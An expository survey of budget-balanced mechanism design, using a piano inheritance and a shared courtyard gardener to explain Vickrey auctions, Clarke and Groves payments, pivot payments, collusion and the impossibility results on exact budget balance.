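# Budget-balanced taxes and transfers for allocating resources: Groves payments, their alternatives, and what happens off equilibrium

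## Sharing resources with payments that cancel out

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies rules for making joint decisions when each person privately knows something relevant to the decision. Budget-balanced mechanism design covers groups whose members may pay one another but neither receive money from outsiders nor pay any to them. When such a group divides a limited resource or chooses a common project, the best choice depends on how much it matters to each member, and each may have reason to exaggerate or understate this. Well-designed payments can remove those reasons, but it is much harder to find payments that do so and also sum to zero.

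*Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) gives the examples of a divorcing couple with one house, children dividing an estate, and several towns that need to put a shared hazardous-waste dump on somebody's land. The estate is a convenient small case.

### One piano and three heirs

Ana, Ben and Carla inherit a piano. It is worth 9 to Ana, 6 to Ben and 1 to Carla, in hundreds of euros, and selling it to a stranger is not worth the trouble. The piano should go to Ana, who values it most. Drawing lots would give it to her only one time in three, for an average value of (9 + 6 + 1)/3, or about 5.3. In the 1980s the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to hand out cellular-telephone licences by lot, and Cramton and colleagues argued that the applicants would do better to pool their claims and decide who got the licences through payments among themselves.

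Asking who wants the piano most fails because all three heirs can name a huge number without paying anything. Suppose instead that the heir with the highest claim takes the piano and pays one third of that claim to each of the other two. If everyone is honest, Ana claims 9, pays 3 to Ben and 3 to Carla, and all three end up 3 better off. But if Ana expects Ben to claim 6, she can claim just above 6, get the piano for about 4 in total, and end up about 5 better off instead of 3. If she guesses too low and claims 5 while Ben claims 6, the piano goes to Ben and the family loses 3 of value.

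In a Vickrey auction, bids are sealed, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey analysed it in 1961, and its payment rule is the earliest of the Groves payments, a family of rules under which honesty is every person's best choice. Ana bids 9, wins, and owes 6. In an ordinary auction she would pay the seller, but here there is no seller. Guo (2009), in *Worst-Case Optimal Redistribution of VCG Payments in Multi-Unit Auctions*, calls this a Vickrey auction without a seller and describes the payment as wasted money. Splitting the 6 between Ben and Carla would give Ben a reason to overbid, because bidding 8 instead of 6 would raise his share from 3 to 4.

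### Values, decisions and messages

Economists usually model people in this position with quasi-linear utility, in which person i's payoff is v_i(k) − t_i. Here k is the decision, v_i(k) is its value to person i in money, and t_i is the payment person i makes, which is negative if they receive money. Many authors, including Narahari (2012) in *Game Theory*, count receipts as positive, so their budget conditions have the opposite sign. Quasi-linear utility means that a euro is worth the same to everyone, however much they have or have already paid. Cramton and colleagues also assume that each partner has enough cash to make any required payment, so the theory does not cover an heir who values the piano at 9 but has 2 in the bank.

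Under quasi-linear utility, a payment from Ana to Ben moves payoff between them without changing the total. The efficient decision therefore maximises the sum of values, regardless of who pays whom. S(v) denotes that maximum sum, where v is the list of everyone's values. For the piano, S(9, 6, 1) = 9.

A mechanism is a rule that turns people's messages into a decision and a payment for each person. The idea comes from Leonid Hurwicz. According to the Nobel Prize (2007) background paper, he defined a mechanism in 1960 as a game in which a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages, including strange and mistaken ones. In a direct mechanism, such as Vickrey's auction, people report their own values. Other mechanisms use shorter messages. When several users share a network link, each user's value is a whole curve, with a figure for every possible data rate. In *A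 General Mechanism Design Methodology for Social Utility Maximization with Linear Constraints* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2018), a user instead sends only a demand and a price for each capacity limit that affects her.

### What people must know about one another

Predicting the messages people will send requires an assumption about what they know. A dominant strategy, such as honest bidding in Vickrey's auction, is best for a person whatever the others do, so a person can choose it without knowing anything about the others.

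In a Bayesian equilibrium, each person's choice is best on average over the values the others might have. People must share beliefs about how those values are distributed and expect the others to follow their equilibrium strategies.

In a Nash equilibrium nobody gains by changing only their own message. Read literally, this requires everyone to know everyone else's values, and to know that the others know them too. Under the rule that the highest claimant pays a third of the claim to each of the others, with ties settled alphabetically, it is a Nash equilibrium for Ana and Ben both to claim 6. Ana is left with 5, and Ben, who receives 2, would still end up with 2 if he outbid her. Both claiming 8 is another equilibrium. Ana gets the piano in every equilibrium (leaving aside randomised claims). Theorists call this full implementation, meaning that all equilibria of the mechanism give the desired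 decision. Sinha and Anastasopoulos object that a designer who does not know people's values can hardly assume that the people know one another's. They instead defend Nash equilibrium as the point at which repeated play settles.

### When the payments balance

Exact balance, also called strong budget balance, means that payments sum to zero, or to the cost of the project if there is one. If two neighbours pay 25 each towards a project that costs 50, the payments balance exactly. No deficit, or weak budget balance, means that payments sum to at least zero, or at least the project's cost, so money may be left over but no outside money is needed.

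A deficit needs a sponsor, and without one some people do not receive the money due to them. A surplus needs no sponsor, but it still reduces the group's total payoff, which equals the value of the decision minus the total of the payments. When Ana pays 6 and nobody in the family receives it, the payoffs are 3, 0 and 0. Giving Ben the piano for nothing would have raised the total to 6, and even drawing lots would have been better for the heirs. Narahari proves more generally that if the decision is inefficient or the payments do not balance exactly, it is possible to make one person better off without hurting another.

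If the mechanism's operator counts as part of society, a surplus is a transfer to the operator rather than a waste. In *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) study one buyer and one seller, and treat the gap between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives as burned money. Even so, they prove that allowing a surplus can sometimes benefit the traders. When traders have dominant strategies and the rule may use chance, it can multiply both traders' expected gains by an arbitrarily large factor, compared with any exactly balanced rule. Without chance it never helps, and it does not help under Bayesian equilibrium with independent values either.

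The mildest budget requirement is that payments sum to zero on average over the values people might have. Suppose each heir's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The second-highest of three such values averages 5, so a bank could pay the heirs 5/3 each in advance, 5 in total, and collect the winner's payment afterwards. The advance does not depend on the bids, so honest bidding stays best. The bank breaks even on average, but it gains 1 if the values are 9, 6 and 1, and loses 3 if they are 9, 2 and 1.

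Under Bayesian equilibrium the heirs can usually do without the bank. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (2022) describes a standard result for one-off decisions. If one mechanism achieves a decision rule with payments that balance on average, another achieves the same rule with payments that balance in every case. Under dominant strategies, no such conversion can work in general and leave the traders as well off, because Babaioff and colleagues found gains from burning money.

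Balance at equilibrium is stricter than balance on average because payments must sum to zero in each case, provided people send equilibrium messages. Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei (2026) use this definition in *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability*, where balance means that payments in their network resource-sharing scheme total zero at the Nash equilibrium. Off-equilibrium balance is stricter still, because payments must sum to zero for every set of messages people could send.

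In a direct mechanism with truth-telling as the equilibrium, these last two requirements coincide. Suppose the payments sum to zero whenever everyone is honest, whatever the true values are. If Ben, whose value is 6, reports 8, the messages are 9, 8 and 1. Three honest heirs with those values would have sent the same messages, and their payments would sum to zero. Payments depend only on the messages, so they also sum to zero after Ben's lie. The same argument holds for any number of liars, as long as each reports a value that somebody could have had, and the organiser can refuse any other report.

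The argument fails when messages are not reports of values. In Sinha and Anastasopoulos's scheme for a single link, each user pays for her share at the average price that the others named, plus a penalty equal to the squared gap between her own price and that average. A further charge applies only when the link has spare capacity. The penalty gives everyone a reason to name the same price, so at a Nash equilibrium all penalties are zero. Each user also receives a rebate calculated only from the others' messages. These rebates return the ordinary charges, so the payments balance.

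Suppose three users, whose demands exactly fill the link, name the prices 2, 2 and 5. The third user owes a penalty of (5 − 2)² = 9, and the other two owe (2 − 3.5)² = 2.25 each, which leaves a surplus of 13.5. These prices are not an equilibrium for any user values, so a guarantee of balance at equilibrium doesn't limit the surplus or deficit they produce. Sinha and Anastasopoulos also construct a larger rebate that returns the penalties too. It balances the payments for every set of messages in which the demands fit within capacity, but it needs at least five users on each link.

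Other kinds of messages need not cause this problem. When the heir with the highest claim pays the other two directly, the payments sum to zero no matter what anyone claims. Van Essen and Walker (2015), in *A Simple Market-Like Allocation Mechanism for Public Goods*, designed a mechanism with the same property because, they argued, people will often be out of equilibrium.

### The right to stay out

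Individual rationality means that nobody is worse off taking part than staying out. Whether it holds depends on what each person gets by staying out. If no heir has a right to the piano until all agree, each gets 0. If each already owns a third, and a third share is worth a third of the piano's value to its owner, Ana gets 3, Ben 2 and Carla 1/3. Interim individual rationality requires that taking part is at least as good on average for a person who knows her own value but not the others'. Ex post individual rationality requires that it is at least as good in every case, after everything is known.

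A bidding game that Cramton and colleagues designed for equal partners shows the difference. The highest bidder takes the piano, and each heir pays their own bid minus the average of the other two. These payments sum to zero for any bids, because each bid is added once in full and subtracted twice at half weight. If values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, an heir with value v bids v³/150 in the Bayesian equilibrium. Ana bids 4.86, Ben 1.44 and Carla almost nothing. Ana takes the piano and pays about 4.14, of which Ben receives 0.99 and Carla 3.14 (the amounts differ by a cent because of rounding).

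Before the bidding, Ben knows only that his own value is 6. He expects to end up with about 2.39, which is more than the 2 that his third is worth to him. After the bidding, he has no piano and only 0.99. The game is interim individually rational but not ex post individually rational.

A common project can leave someone worse off in the same way. In Narahari's example, two people share a cost of 50 equally, and the project is worth 60 to one and 20 to the other. Building it is efficient and the payments of 25 each cover the cost exactly, but the second person loses 5. Van Essen and Walker note that most writers check individual rationality only at equilibrium. In Van Essen and Walker's own mechanism, a trader who makes only proposals she would accept cannot end up worse off than with no trade, whatever the other trader proposes.

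### Four aims in competition

A designer would like an efficient decision, incentives to send the right messages, payments that balance, and people who take part willingly. Guo sorts the proposals for auctions like the heirs' by which of these aims each gives up. Some weaken the incentives, some allow a less efficient decision, some can run a deficit, and some, including Guo's own, leave a little money undistributed.

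The severity of the conflict depends on what values people can have. If staying out gives each heir 0, Vickrey's auction for the piano has dominant strategies and is efficient, individually rational and free of deficits, but its payments do not balance exactly. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that no mechanism has all four of these properties when a decision may help or harm each person by any amount.

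Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, compares avoiding a deficit with exact balance by what a designer must know in advance about the maximal total S(v). For three people whose total is 9, knowing that the total lies between 6 and 9 is enough to avoid a deficit. Exact balance requires knowing that the total is 9, since Nakamura shows that it becomes impossible again if the designer cannot rule out even one other positive total. Designers seldom have such information. The oldest approach does not require it, and keeps efficiency and dominant strategies but allows a surplus or deficit.

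## 1961 to 1973: Groves payments and why truth-telling is best

### Why economists expected people to hide their demand

In the 1950s the problem of hidden values looked hardest for public goods, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. Paul Samuelson wrote in 1954 that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" about such goods and to pretend to be less interested in them than they are (quoted in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind*, Economic Sociology, 2017). His later examples of such goods were an outdoor circus and national defence.

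Ana, Ben and Carla share a courtyard and want to hire a gardener for a few hours a month, at 12 euros an hour. After q hours, a little more gardening is worth 10 − q euros an hour to Ana, 8 − q to Ben and 6 − q to Carla. All three benefit from the same hour, so they should add time until the sum of these values equals the gardener's price. That gives 24 − 3q = 12, or four hours.

At four hours, a little more gardening is worth 6 an hour to Ana, 4 to Ben and 2 to Carla. If they pay those rates for all four hours, they pay 24, 16 and 8, which covers the bill of 48. But if Carla claims that gardening is worth nothing to her, the reports make three hours look like the right amount. She then pays nothing and enjoys three hours worth 13.50 to her. If she had reported honestly, she would have paid 8 for four hours worth 16 to her, a net gain of 8.

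Samuelson had no remedy for free riding. Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician* recounts that he considered indoctrinating people to report honestly but did not expect them to comply. In 1955, Samuelson's *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure* described the "fatal inability of any decentralized market or voting mechanism" to reach the best outcome. According to Albert and Hahnel's *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, the theory of public finance had advanced little by 1970. Someone who knew everyone's preferences could work out the efficient outcomes, but free riding kept markets from reaching them.

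### Vickrey's two schemes

The first payments that made truth-telling the best strategy came from work on private goods. Abba Lerner had suggested that a state agency could correct markets with too few traders by buying and selling at the competitive price. Vickrey pointed out in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) that the agency would have to learn that price from the traders, who would gain by understating what they wanted to buy or sell.

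Vickrey proposed paying each seller according to what the other traders reported. For the tenth unit, a seller receives the price that would have emerged if this seller had supplied only ten. A corresponding rule sets what buyers pay. With one buyer who values a single unit at 9 and one seller who can make it for 6, the buyer pays 6 and the seller receives 9. Neither can improve their price by lying, since a lie can only change whether they trade. However, the agency loses 3 on the trade.

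Vickrey thought this loss would probably rule the scheme out in practice, because raising public money has costs of its own. The scheme also gave large firms better average prices than small ones, which gave firms a reason to merge. He looked for cheaper versions, but each one seemed either to require outside information about the right price or to bring back the reason to lie.

Vickrey was more hopeful about selling a single indivisible object, for which he proposed the second-price auction now named after him. Bidding below your true value doesn't lower the price you would pay, and may lose you an object worth having at that price. Bidding above it wins you additional auctions only when the price exceeds your value. Bidders therefore don't need to study their rivals, which Vickrey considered a large saving in effort. He also found that charging the third-highest bid would be no better,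 because people would then bid above their values.

Stamp dealers had sold this way in the nineteenth century (Lucking-Reiley 2000, *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*). Vickrey contributed the analysis. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) credits him and John Harsanyi with extending game theory so that it could be used to study auctions where each bidder knows something the others don't.

### Clarke's charges for a public good

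Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, addressed Samuelson's problem. His scheme assigns each person a share of the price before anyone reports anything. In the courtyard example, suppose each person's share is 4 euros an hour. If someone reports nothing, the organiser assumes that gardening is worth exactly the assigned price to them.

If Ana had stayed silent, Ben's and Carla's reports would have led to three hours, and she would have paid 3 × 4 = 12 euros. Her report cannot change this part of her bill, but it raises the amount to four hours. For the extra hour, she pays the part of the gardener's price that Ben's and Carla's reported values do not cover. This shortfall rises from 4 to 6 euros an hour during that hour, so she pays 5 euros for an hour that is worth 6.50 to her. Her total is 17 euros.

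Carla's report, by contrast, reduces the gardener's hours from five to four. The others would have charged her 20 for five hours, and she gets 3 back for the change, so she also pays 17. Ben's report doesn't change the hours, and he pays 16. The three payments add up to 50, which is 2 more than the bill.

Clarke showed that the contributions always cover the cost and usually exceed it. He expected the excess to be tiny in groups of any size. Under simplifying assumptions about demand, it is at most 0.05 per cent of the cost when there are more than ten people and each person's assigned price is about 10 per cent away from what the last unit is worth to them. In the three-person courtyard it is about 4 per cent.

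Carla values four hours at 16 and pays 17, so she would have preferred no gardener at all. Reporting honestly was still better for her than silence, which would have left her with a net loss of 2.50.

### Groves and the managers of a firm

In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) considered large organisations in which the head divides a scarce resource among divisions, but only the division managers know how well each could use it. A manager who keeps a share of their own division's profit has a reason to exaggerate how well it could use the resource. Groves proposed adding to each division's profit the amount that the head, given all the messages, expects the other divisions to earn, and then subtracting a constant. Under this rule, other managers affect a manager's pay only through their messages. Ordinary profit-sharing would also give everyone the same goal, but each manager's pay would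 suffer from the others' bad decisions.

Groves proved that honest messages and good decisions form a Nash equilibrium. He did not require the payments to balance. He regarded pay as a "success indicator" that need not add up to any particular part of the firm's profit.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, describes the 1973 setting as one of partial communication, where managers cannot tell the head everything. He credits the full-communication case to later work by Groves and Loeb. When people can report their values in full, Groves payments make honesty a dominant strategy, and the proof is short.

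### The derivation

Let r_j(k) be the value that person j reports for decision k. The organiser chooses the decision k* with the largest total of reported values. A Groves payment for person i is

t_i = h_i(others' reports) − the sum of r_j(k*) over everyone except i.

The function h_i can be anything, provided that i's own report does not enter it. Under quasi-linear utility, i's payoff is v_i(k*) − t_i. Putting the payment into this gives

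payoff of i = [v_i(k*) + the sum of r_j(k*) over everyone except i] − h_i(others' reports).

Person i has no influence on the last term. The bracket contains i's true value plus everyone else's reported value, and i can affect it only by changing which decision the organiser chooses. If i reports truthfully, the organiser chooses the decision that maximises the bracket, so a lie cannot make it larger.

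Telling the truth is best for i even if the others' reports are mistaken or malicious. The argument does assume that i cares only about i's own value and payment, and that i takes the other reports as given.

Vickrey's and Clarke's payments both have this form. The lone seller in Vickrey's market receives the buyer's reported value, 9, which is a payment of −9 with h = 0. In Clarke's scheme, the organiser subtracts the gardener's bill from the others' value. Ana's h is 9, the net gain Ben and Carla would have had from three hours if she had stayed silent. With four hours, their value less the whole bill is 40 − 48 = −8, so she pays 9 − (−8) = 17, as before.

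### Choosing the term that a person cannot affect

All Groves payments give the same incentives, but they collect very different amounts of money. In the earlier piano auction, Ana wins because she values the piano at 9, while the other two bidders value it at 6 and 1.

With h = 0, each heir receives the value that the others get from the decision. Ana receives nothing, because the decision gives Ben and Carla no value. Ben and Carla each receive 9, so the payments are 0, −9 and −9, and someone must supply the total of 18. All three heirs end up with 9, the whole value of the piano. Green, Kohlberg and Laffont (1976), in *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free-Rider Problem*, note that with N people this rule always pays out N − 1 times the value of the project, and they reject it as impractical.

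An extra flat charge of 6 per heir offsets the deficit only when the piano is worth 9 to its keenest heir. The payments then become 6, −3 and −3, which sum to zero, and honesty is still a dominant strategy. If the values were 12, 6 and 1, the same charge would leave a deficit of 6. If they were 3, 2 and 1, it would produce a surplus of 12 and leave every heir 3 worse off than if there had been no piano. Green and colleagues make the same objection to a large flat charge on public projects, since people would owe it even when the project did not go ahead. The charge has to depend on the others' reports, but no such charge balances the payments for every possible set of values.

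The pivot payment sets h_i equal to the largest total value the others could have reached without i, so each person pays the difference between that total and what the others actually get. Without Ana, Ben would have taken the piano and the others' total would have been 6. With her it is 0, so she pays 6. The others' total is 9 with or without Ben, so he pays 0, and so does Carla. The surplus is therefore 6. Ana pays because she is pivotal, meaning that her report changes the decision. The pivot payment is also called the VCG payment, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves.

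Pivot payments cannot produce a deficit here, whatever anyone reports. Each person pays the difference between the largest total reported value the others could reach and the others' total under the decision taken. This difference is never negative, because the decision taken was one of the available options.

The proof depends on the others having the same options without i, which is true in Vickrey's auction but not in his market. If the piano belongs to the family, Ben and Carla can still allocate it between them after Ana leaves, but if a lone seller leaves the market, the buyer has nothing to buy. The buyer gets 9 with the seller and at most 0 without, so the seller's payment is 0 − 9 = −9.

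If values are never negative, the pivot payment also never leaves an honest person worse off than staying out with nothing. The total value of the chosen decision, counting i, is at least as large as that of the decision the others would have made without i. That decision is worth h_i to the others and at least zero to i, so the bracket in the payoff formula is at least h_i and i's payoff is at least zero. In the auction, a truthful winner therefore never pays more than the piano is worth to them.

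If values can be negative, the guarantee is weaker. Suppose the town offers to put up a streetlight outside the house at no charge, provided the reported values sum to zero or more. The light is worth 6 euros to Ana, 6 to Ben and −10 to Carla, whose bedroom faces the street. The total is 2, so the light goes up. Without Ana's report the total would have been −4 and the light would not have gone up, so she pays 4 for the loss she imposes on the others. Ben pays 4 for the same reason. Carla pays nothing but loses 10. She is no worse off than if she had kept quiet and let the other two decide, which is how Green and colleagues define the alternative to taking part, but she is 10 euros worse off than if the town had never made the offer.

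The light creates 2 in value and the payments take away 8, so the three are also worse off as a group, by 6, unless the money is returned to them. Green and colleagues show that pivot payments on a public project can reach half the sum of the absolute values of all the reports. The payments reach that level when the reported gains and losses exactly cancel, which is when the decision matters least.

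Even so, the pivot rule remains the standard of comparison. In *Endogenous shareholding auctions*, Mackenzie and Trudeau (2026) compare their auctions with it and note that when there are only existing objects to hand out, the participants as a group lose some money under every Groves rule. Rebates can reduce the amount.

### Equilibria in which people lie

A dominant strategy is a best reply to whatever the others do, but it need not be the only one. Suppose the streetlight is worth only 1 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and still −10 to Carla. If all three are honest, the total is −8 and the light does not go up. Carla's report has changed the decision, so she pays 2, the amount the others would have gained from the light.

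Now let Ana and Ben each report 20 while Carla honestly reports −10. The total is 30 and the light goes up. Without Ana's report the total would still have been 10, so the light would have gone up anyway. The same is true of Ben's report, and Carla's didn't change the outcome either, so nobody pays anything. The payoffs are 1, 1 and −10, a total loss of 8.

This is a Nash equilibrium. To stop the light, Ana would have to report a loss of more than 10, and she would then pay 10 for overriding the other two. Carla would have to report a loss of more than 40 and pay 40, which is far worse for her than living with the light. Payments that sum to zero therefore do not show that the decision is good. Here they sum to zero even though the project destroys value, whereas honest reports lead to the right decision and a surplus of 2.

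The piano auction has such equilibria as well. If Ben bids 10 while Ana and Carla bid 0, Ben gets the piano for nothing. Ana could win only by bidding above 10 and paying 10 for something worth 9 to her. The piano goes to Ben even though Ana values it more, but the family keeps the 6 that honest bidding would have cost it.

The pivot payment does not achieve full implementation, because some of its Nash equilibria give the wrong decision. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) compares Western mechanism design with a Russian tradition that began in 1969. Researchers in that tradition can score a rule by its best equilibrium or by its worst. In the streetlight example, the pivot payment scores 0 by its best equilibrium and −8 by its worst.

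How much this matters depends on whether people would ever reach the bad equilibrium. Reporting 20 never earns Ana more than the truth would, and if Ben reports his true value of 1, the light still goes up and she pays 9 for something worth 1 to her. Someone who doesn't know the others' plans has no reason to take that risk, though experiments have since found that people facing pivot payments often do not report their true values. If Ana and Ben can talk first, they have a good reason to take the risk.

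### Collusion

Ana and Ben can easily keep an agreement to report 20 each, and neither has to pay the other. Ben gains nothing by reporting his true value instead, because he gets the light for free either way, whereas members of a price-fixing cartel can usually profit by secretly breaking their agreement.

The trick also works in large groups. If everyone else's honest reports sum to a loss of a million, two people who each claim a gain of a million or more can get the project approved and pay nothing, because neither report alone is decisive. A ceiling on reports would help. If nobody may claim more than 5, Ana and Ben can still get the light approved despite Carla's −10, but each then owes 5 for a benefit of 1. However, anyone who truly values the light at more than 5 could not report that value.

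Clarke was less worried about side deals. He argued that people might cooperate to avoid the surplus, either by coordinating their reports or by renegotiating the assigned prices, and that neither would change the quantity from its best level. In the courtyard, if the three agree to change their assigned prices from 4 each to 6, 4 and 2, the surplus of 2 disappears and they still hire the gardener for four hours. His conclusion holds when everybody joins the deal, because the group gains most when it makes the best decision and wastes no money. But Ana and Ben's deal leaves out Carla, who bears the loss. She would pay each of them 2 to drop it, but only if she knew about it and could trust them to keep their word.

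In Vickrey's auction, collusion usually changes the price but not who wins. Ana could pay Ben to bid nothing, and she would then win the piano for Carla's bid of 1 instead of Ben's 6. Vickrey set collusion aside in arguing that honest bidding is best, but he worried that the winner and the seller's agent might bribe the second-highest bidder to keep quiet, so that the price falls to the third-highest bid. He also foresaw that a seller might plant a false bid just under the highest one, and recommended that a trustworthy third party collect all the bids and hand them over together. This protects the winner from the seller but doesn't stop bidders from colluding before they bid. Green and colleagues called manipulation by groups a difficult problem and left it open.

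## 1974 to 1990: Groves payments cannot balance in general

In the 1970s economists asked whether Groves payments could always sum to zero with some choice of the term h_i, which person i's own report cannot affect. They also asked whether payments outside the Groves family could do so. Except in special cases, neither is possible.

### No other payments keep people honest

Suppose Ben reports 6 for the piano and Carla reports 1. Any two reports by Ana that lead to the same decision must cost her the same, because otherwise she would always send the cheaper one. So she faces only two amounts, one if she gets the piano and one if she doesn't. An efficient rule gives her the piano whenever it is worth more than 6 to her. If winning cost her 7 more than losing, she would claim too little when her value was 6.50. If it cost only 5 more, she would claim too much when her value was 5.50. The difference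 must be exactly 6, which is what Ben loses when she wins. The organiser can also charge or pay Ana an amount that is the same whether or not she wins and depends only on Ben's and Carla's reports, and her total is then a Groves payment.

For a quantity, such as hours of gardening, the same reasoning works in small steps. Suppose Ana moves her report slightly away from the truth and the hours change a little. Honesty is best for her only if her value and her payment change by the same amount, and the hours are efficient only if the change in her value offsets the change in the others' value. Her payment must therefore rise by whatever the others lose. Adding up these steps gives a payment equal to minus the others' value, plus an amount that does not depend on her report.

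Holmstrom gives this derivation for values that a single number can describe. Green and Laffont had proved in 1977 that only Groves payments work if people might hold any values, or any continuous ones. That left open whether other payments would work if the organiser could rule out some values in advance. Holmstrom's main theorem mostly settles this by extending their result to every set of possible values in which one value function can change smoothly into any other without leaving the set. Other payments therefore still fail if the organiser knows that values are concave, or even quadratic. According to Yoon (2021), Carbajal found a necessary and sufficient condition in 2010 for only Groves payments to work.

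The argument about Ana relied on in-between values such as 6.50. Without them, other payments can work. Suppose only Ana and Ben inherit, and the piano is worth either 0 or 1 to each. If only one claims 1, that heir gets the piano and pays the other 0.50. If both claim 1, Ana gets it and pays Ben 0.50. If neither does, they give it away. Honesty is a dominant strategy, the decision is efficient and the payments always sum to zero. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) derives a wider family of payments for sets of possible values with gaps like this one.

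Kinks can have a similar effect. In an example by Holmstrom, one person's value has a kink at the efficient decision. Even a small lie then leaves this person noticeably worse off, so the organiser can add a modest reward for higher reports without tempting anyone to lie.

### A test for balance

When n people make Groves payments, each person's value enters the payments of the n − 1 others. The payments therefore add up to

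total payment = the sum of h_i(v_-i) − (n − 1)S(v),

where v_-i is the list of everyone's values except i's. Exact balance requires

the sum of h_i(v_-i) = (n − 1)S(v)

for every possible list of values v. Dividing by n − 1 shows that S must be a sum of n parts, each of which leaves out one person's value. If S does split in this way, the organiser can set each h_i to n − 1 times the part that leaves out person i, and the payments will balance.

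A short calculation can show that no such split exists. It takes two possible values for each person, one high and one low, and finds S for every combination. It then adds the results for combinations with an even number of low values and subtracts the others. A part that leaves out Ana is the same whether her value is high or low, and those two cases have opposite signs, so the part cancels out. Every other part cancels in the same way. So if S splits, the signed sum, called the n-fold cross-difference, must be zero.

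For a single object with two bidders and values of 0 or 1, the cross-difference is

S(1,1) − S(1,0) − S(0,1) + S(0,0) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

With three bidders the sum is 1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = 1, because S is 1 unless all three values are 0. As more bidders are added, the sum alternates between −1 and 1, so it is never 0 and no Groves payments can balance in these cases. The half-price rule balanced because it is not a Groves rule, but it stops working if values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An heir with a value of 0.40 who won by reporting honestly would have to pay 0.50. When all values in that range are possible, only Groves payments give both honesty and efficiency, so no payments can give honesty, efficiency and exact balance.

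Suppose the three heirs have high values of 9, 6 and 1, and each has a low value of 0. The total is 9 when all three values are high and 0 when all are low. If only one heir's value is low, the total is 6 when it is the first heir's and 9 when it is the second's or third's. If only one heir's value is high, the total equals that value, which is 9, 6 or 1. The cross-difference is therefore 9 − (6 + 9 + 9) + (9 + 6 + 1) − 0 = 1.

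This number also sets a minimum for the imbalance. The total payment is the sum of the h_i minus 2S, so its signed sum over the eight combinations is −2. Whatever h_i the organiser chooses, at least one combination must leave a surplus or deficit of 0.25 or more, which is 25 euros. If each heir's value could be either 0 or 9, the same calculation would give at least 225 euros.

Balance requires the cross-difference to be zero for every choice of high and low values, so a single zero does not prove that balance is possible. Suppose a streetlight is worth either 1 or −1 to each of three neighbours. S is 3 if all of them like it, 1 if two do and 0 otherwise, so the cross-difference is 3 − 3 + 0 − 0 = 0. If the low value is −2 instead, one opponent cancels the gain of the other two, so S is 0 when only two like it and the cross-difference is 3.

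Green and Laffont (1979) credit the result that Groves payments cannot balance in general to Hurwicz in 1975, to their own work of 1976 and to Walker in 1976, each in a different setting.

### How often the payments fail to balance

Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, showed that in a broad class of problems with transferable money, any rule that nobody can manipulate gives inefficient outcomes almost everywhere, where efficiency includes not wasting money. This is stronger than ruling out exact balance, which takes only one bad combination of values, because a rule that failed only rarely might still be useful.

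Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, extended this to economies in which people trade ordinary goods. If the participants cannot be divided into groups with no potential conflicts between them, any continuous rule that makes honesty dominant produces inefficient outcomes for an open and dense set of preferences. This means that any list of preferences for which the rule works has others arbitrarily close to it for which the rule fails, and the rule also fails for all lists close enough to those. The result also covers rules in which people send messages other than reports of their preferences, as long as they have dominant strategies.

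The word "continuous" matters because a yes-or-no decision changes abruptly as values change. If a streetlight is worth 5 to each of three neighbours, nobody is pivotal, so all pivot payments are zero and stay zero after any small change in the values. The pivot rule can therefore be fully efficient over a region of cases, but not in others.

Density is also a weak property, because a dense set can be small. The fractions, for example, come arbitrarily close to every point on the number line but have a total length of zero. Tierney (2016), in *On the Manipulability of Efficient Exchange Rules*, identifies a large class of trading problems with quasi-linear utility where people can manipulate any efficient rule in a dense set of cases. Tierney (2019) warns that such sets may be quite small, so he also proves that the failure is typical in a stronger sense.

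### Exceptions

The courtyard is an exception. After q hours, and after subtracting a 4-euro share of the gardener's hourly price, a little more gardening is worth 6 − q euros an hour to Ana, 4 − q to Ben and 2 − q to Carla. Write θ_1, θ_2 and θ_3 for the starting numbers 6, 4 and 2, which only the neighbours themselves know. The efficient amount is (θ_1 + θ_2 + θ_3)/3, or four hours, and the largest total net value is

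S = (θ_1 + θ_2 + θ_3)²/6 = 24.

Multiplying out the square gives only terms such as θ_1² and θ_1θ_2, which involve at most two people. With three neighbours, every term omits at least one of them, so S splits and the payments can balance. They cannot balance with only two neighbours, because the term θ_1θ_2 involves both.

To balance the budget, each neighbour makes the pivot payment and gets back one twelfth of the squared difference between the other two neighbours' numbers. Clarke's scheme charged Ana 17, Ben 16 and Carla 17, which was 2 more than the bill. Ana now gets back (4 − 2)²/12, or 0.33, Ben (6 − 2)²/12, or 1.33, and Carla (6 − 4)²/12, or 0.33. Ana and Carla then pay 16.67 each and Ben pays 14.67, which covers the bill of 48 exactly. Nobody can change their own refund, so honesty remains a dominant strategy. Carla still pays more than the 16 that four hours are worth to her. The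 formula assumes that the group, and each pair within it, would want to buy some gardening.

Groves and Loeb discovered this exception in 1975. *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Laffont and Maskin, 1980) explored how far it extends by turning the cross-difference into a condition on derivatives, which can be checked without constructing any payments. If neighbours agree on what the first moment of gardening is worth but differ in how quickly that value falls, balance is impossible for any number of people. Balance also fails for several families of values with logarithms, exponentials or cubes. Laffont and Maskin conjectured that the quadratic case was the only interesting exception.

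That was too pessimistic for larger groups. Suppose that q hours are worth θ_i·q − (2/3)q^(3/2) to person i, after subtracting their share of the price. With four people, the efficient amount is (Σθ_i/4)², and S is (Σθ_i)³/48. Each term in the expanded cube involves at most three people, so it leaves out at least one of the four, and the payments can balance.

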